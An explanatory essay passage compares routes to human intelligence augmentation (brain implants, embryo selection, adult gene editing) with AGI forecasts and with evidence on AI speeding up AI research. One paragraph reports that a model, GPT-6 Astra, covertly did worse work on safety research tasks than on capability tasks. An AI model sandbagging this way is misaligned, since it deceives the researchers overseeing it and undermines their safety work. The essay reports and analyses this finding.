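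Newer targets are just as ambitious. In September 2025 Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, said he envisaged an otherwise healthy person getting an implant in about three to four years, according to Bloomberg. Meeting that target would take only one volunteer in a trial, which is far less than approval for sale. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company had told investors it expected to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031. Neuralink added roughly ten participants between January and late November 2026. To go from ten a year to 20,000 by 2031, it would have to multiply its yearly total by about 4.6 every year for five years.

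Some healthy people also have to want an implant. Musk has said he wants implants to be available to any consumer, and Neuralink designed a surgical chair for what he imagines as a routine 30-minute procedure, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*. The neuroscientist Krishna Shenoy, a paid consultant to the company, told its author that he supported any therapeutic use but opposed consumer implants. He worried about linking brains directly to social media and about implants that only some people could afford.

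A consumer implant would not by itself improve anyone's reasoning, even if it arrived on time. If it only relays a language model, it belongs in the fifth row of the table of events, and the sixth row would still be empty.

### Genetic and other routes

The best-known estimates for making people themselves more intelligent come from Nick Bostrom's work with Carl Shulman and appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). They concern embryo selection, in which parents using IVF have several embryos genetically tested and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence.

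The sums are simple. Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the gain is

1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

| Embryos to choose from | Largest expected gain in IQ points |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
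| 1,000 | 24.3 |

Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only roughly doubles the gain, so returns within a single generation diminish quickly. These figures are also maximums, because they assume that genetic tests capture all the relevant differences. If a test's predictions correlated only 0.5 with those differences, the gain from ten embryos would fall to about 6 points. The start-up Heliospect was quoting parents a gain of more than 6 points in 2024, according to The Guardian.

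Embryo selection would have a much larger effect if it were repeated. If scientists could make eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, they could breed several generations in the laboratory and select embryos in each. Bostrom estimated that five rounds, each choosing one embryo in ten, could raise IQ by up to 65 points. He thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence, and that biological enhancement was clearly feasible but slow. A child selected as an embryo in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2047.

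Selection also fits badly with the idea of augmenting someone. It determines which child is born without improving any embryo, and that child has no earlier score *B* to compare her with. Selection could one day produce thousands of people with remarkable minds, none of whom had been augmented in the sense of becoming more able than before. This hardly matters to someone who wants better scientists, but it might affect the answer to a forecasting question about "augmented humans".

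Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who wants to make such people possible, compared a wider range of routes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). These included editing genes in adult brains, connecting brains to one another, and adding far more electronic connections within a brain. He thought genetic changes before birth were the most likely to work. His summary table gives estimates for each method, but he labels them as made-up numbers, which is a good reason to be cautious about any date in this area. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a 2025 follow-up, covers the genetic techniques in more detail.

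Editing adults' genes would avoid the twenty-year wait. The pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman proposed this in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023). The treatment would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells and safely make hundreds of changes, each with a tiny effect. Many of the genes involved may also act while the brain is growing, in which case changing them at 35 would achieve little. If the idea works, it would fill the last row of the table sooner than anything else proposed, but nobody has raised an adult's intelligence this way.

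### Which comes first

"AI overtakes people" is as hard to define as "augmentation". After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive agreed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of the first people to use the term AGI, disagreed, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). DeepMind defines AGI as having all the human brain's cognitive abilities, while OpenAI has defined it as being able to do most economically valuable cognitive work. Legg thought Astra didn't meet even OpenAI's definition, and he kept his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

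In an interview with Axios, Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, gave 2030 as his central estimate and said 2029 was possible. Others have moved to earlier dates. After the research group METR reported on how fast AI is accelerating its own development, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made 2027 his baseline for an intelligence explosion, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #194*. Thezvi thought many people had changed their estimates too much, and advised readers to prepare both for things to go crazy in 2027 and for 2029 to look mostly normal.

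On these dates, whether augmented humans come before AGI depends much more on the definition of "augmented" than on the definition of AGI. If language models count as augmentation, it came first, in 2022, whether AGI arrived this autumn or arrives in 2030. If augmentation means an implant on sale to healthy people, AGI comes first on either date, because the forecasters' date for the implant is 2034. Selected children would come later still.

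Under the narrow definition, the answer could still change if AI sped up biology or progress in AI stalled. But a forecaster who confidently says that augmentation will come first is most likely defining it broadly.

### Augmenting humans first

Some people think the order ought to be the other way round. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and suggest using the time to make some humans more intelligent. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

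1. A superhuman AI whose goals conflicted with ours could kill everyone.
2. Today's researchers don't know how to give an AI reliably safe goals, and they may not get a second try.
3. Much more intelligent people would have a better chance of finding out how, and of noticing when a plan only looks sound.
4. So humanity should augment people first and build superhuman AI later, if at all.

Musk's argument sounds similar to Yudkowsky and Soares's, but he wants people to keep up with AI, whereas they want AI development to wait. According to Erler and Müller's summary, he argues that AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Erler and Müller note that how this merging would work is much less clear.

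The proposal is meaningful only under a narrow definition of augmentation. If language models count, more than a billion people have already augmented themselves, so the condition in step 4 is met and AI companies can go ahead, which nobody who makes the proposal intends. The definition probably has to be the narrowest one, since neither coffee nor a cursor implant would produce the people step 3 requires.

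A broad definition still has a problem if it requires a great deal of augmentation instead of a little. A future language model might make its users far more capable than today's does, but this gain comes from AI, so it can't give people a lead over AI.

In the previous section's example, a woman who scores 60 alone scores 75 with a model that scores 80 by itself. If a new model scores 95 and she scores 90 with its help, she has gained 15 points but is still 5 points behind the model. If a gene edit instead raised her own score from 60 to 90, she would beat the old model without using it, and would keep her 90 however the company changed its software. But she would fall behind the new model, which is why the proposal also needs a halt.

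The relay implant counts as augmentation on the bodily definition, but it is no better than the chat for this purpose because it would get smarter only when the language model did. The useful distinction here is between an ability that depends on AI and one that doesn't, regardless of whether the device is inside the body.

Trust is also a problem, because someone who relies on a model to judge whether that same model is safe has no independent check. Unlike a notebook, a model can do worse work depending on the subject, without telling its user. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as improving AI's capabilities. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably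 have been right for many such safety research tasks, like teaching models to evade monitoring.

Even on the narrow definition, the proposal has problems. The genetic routes need a decades-long halt to AI development that rival countries and companies would all have to respect. More intelligent people might also choose to build AI faster. Bostrom noted in 2014 that cognitive enhancement would speed up science in general, including work on machine intelligence. Without an enforceable halt, augmenting people first could shorten the time before AI is built, which the proposal was meant to put to good use.

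### Whether tools can help anyway

People who favour building AI carefully can reply that researchers don't need to be ahead of AI to make it safe. They need to solve certain problems, and a tool can help with those even if it is more capable than the person using it. For example, checking a proof is often easier than finding one. Researchers can also use an older model they have studied for years to examine a newer one, so that they don't have to rely on the new model's assessment of itself.

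OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher and help solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The company says it has already built the equivalent of a research intern and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It adds that this doesn't mean rapid self-improvement is necessarily worth pursuing.

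Tools without a lead can still be useful, as this reply says, but whether they make the outcome safer depends on which research they speed up more. Suppose that, at the present pace, making AI safe would take 20 years of research and building dangerously capable AI would take 5. If tools triple the speed of both, safety takes 6.7 years and dangerous AI takes 1.7, so dangerous AI still comes first. For safety to finish first, tools would have to speed up safety research more than four times as much as they speed up work on dangerous AI. A halt would instead add years to the time it takes to build dangerous AI.

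The numbers are invented, but they show why it isn't enough for AI to help safety researchers. In the Astra tests, AI helped capabilities research more than safety research. Those tests covered only one model on one set of tasks, and OpenAI had reported almost no gap between the two for an earlier model.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research is a good place to look for the tools' effect, because its researchers have the best models and unusually large budgets. The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed, and companies don't all measure the same thing.

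In October, Google DeepMind published a safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company had found no significant end-to-end speed-up of its AI research and rated the risk from such a speed-up as low for now. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely on their own, up from 7.5% in April. People remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

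DeepMind's judgement rests partly on a survey of 12 senior staff and partly on an index of Gemini's performance across 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The figures are compatible with no speed-up, or with a substantial one that a few months of data can't confirm. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

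Seven weeks later, by contrast, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed faster model development and better performance to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). Something may have changed in those weeks, since Google had released more models, but he also had to reassure investors about roughly $205 billion of spending this year.

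A difference in meaning would explain much of the gap. In the loose sense, agents that help researchers with parts of the job count as recursive self-improvement, while DeepMind's report looked for a measurable speed-up of the whole process. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used both senses in one interview. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he said that self-improvement loops already work alongside researchers in various parts of model development, but that "we are pretty far from the end state". By contrast, most researchers interviewed for a Gladstone AI report in October expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

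*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that specialists at a workshop had already split along these lines. Some saw AI's role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. This is the argument about whether a language model augments its user or is only a tool, applied to research.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what its agents can do alone. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title as the original, estimates that they succeed on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varies widely by type of task, with 79% for watching over a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People may have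 changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise doesn't measure only improvements in the models.

OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Asked separately about staff, they gave a median of 40%. Yet people still came up with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers working on safety and on later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the initial training had developed ideas together with an agent. One of them thought he was still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure that this would last.

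The same article reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster, though the periods and the versions of the index differ. So far, the amount of agent work has grown many times over while the pace of progress has changed much less, just as the programmers wrote far more code but released only 30% more software.

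The clearest safety-related increase in OpenAI's report is in human work. Documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The rise came from hiring and from existing researchers moving into this work, so it didn't require better tools or smarter people.

In the example with 20 years and 5 years, moving researchers to safety work shortens the 20 years. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked for a way to lengthen the 5 years. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Pacing doesn't depend on augmenting anyone, but the slower ways to make people more intelligent would need something like it to have any chance of arriving first.
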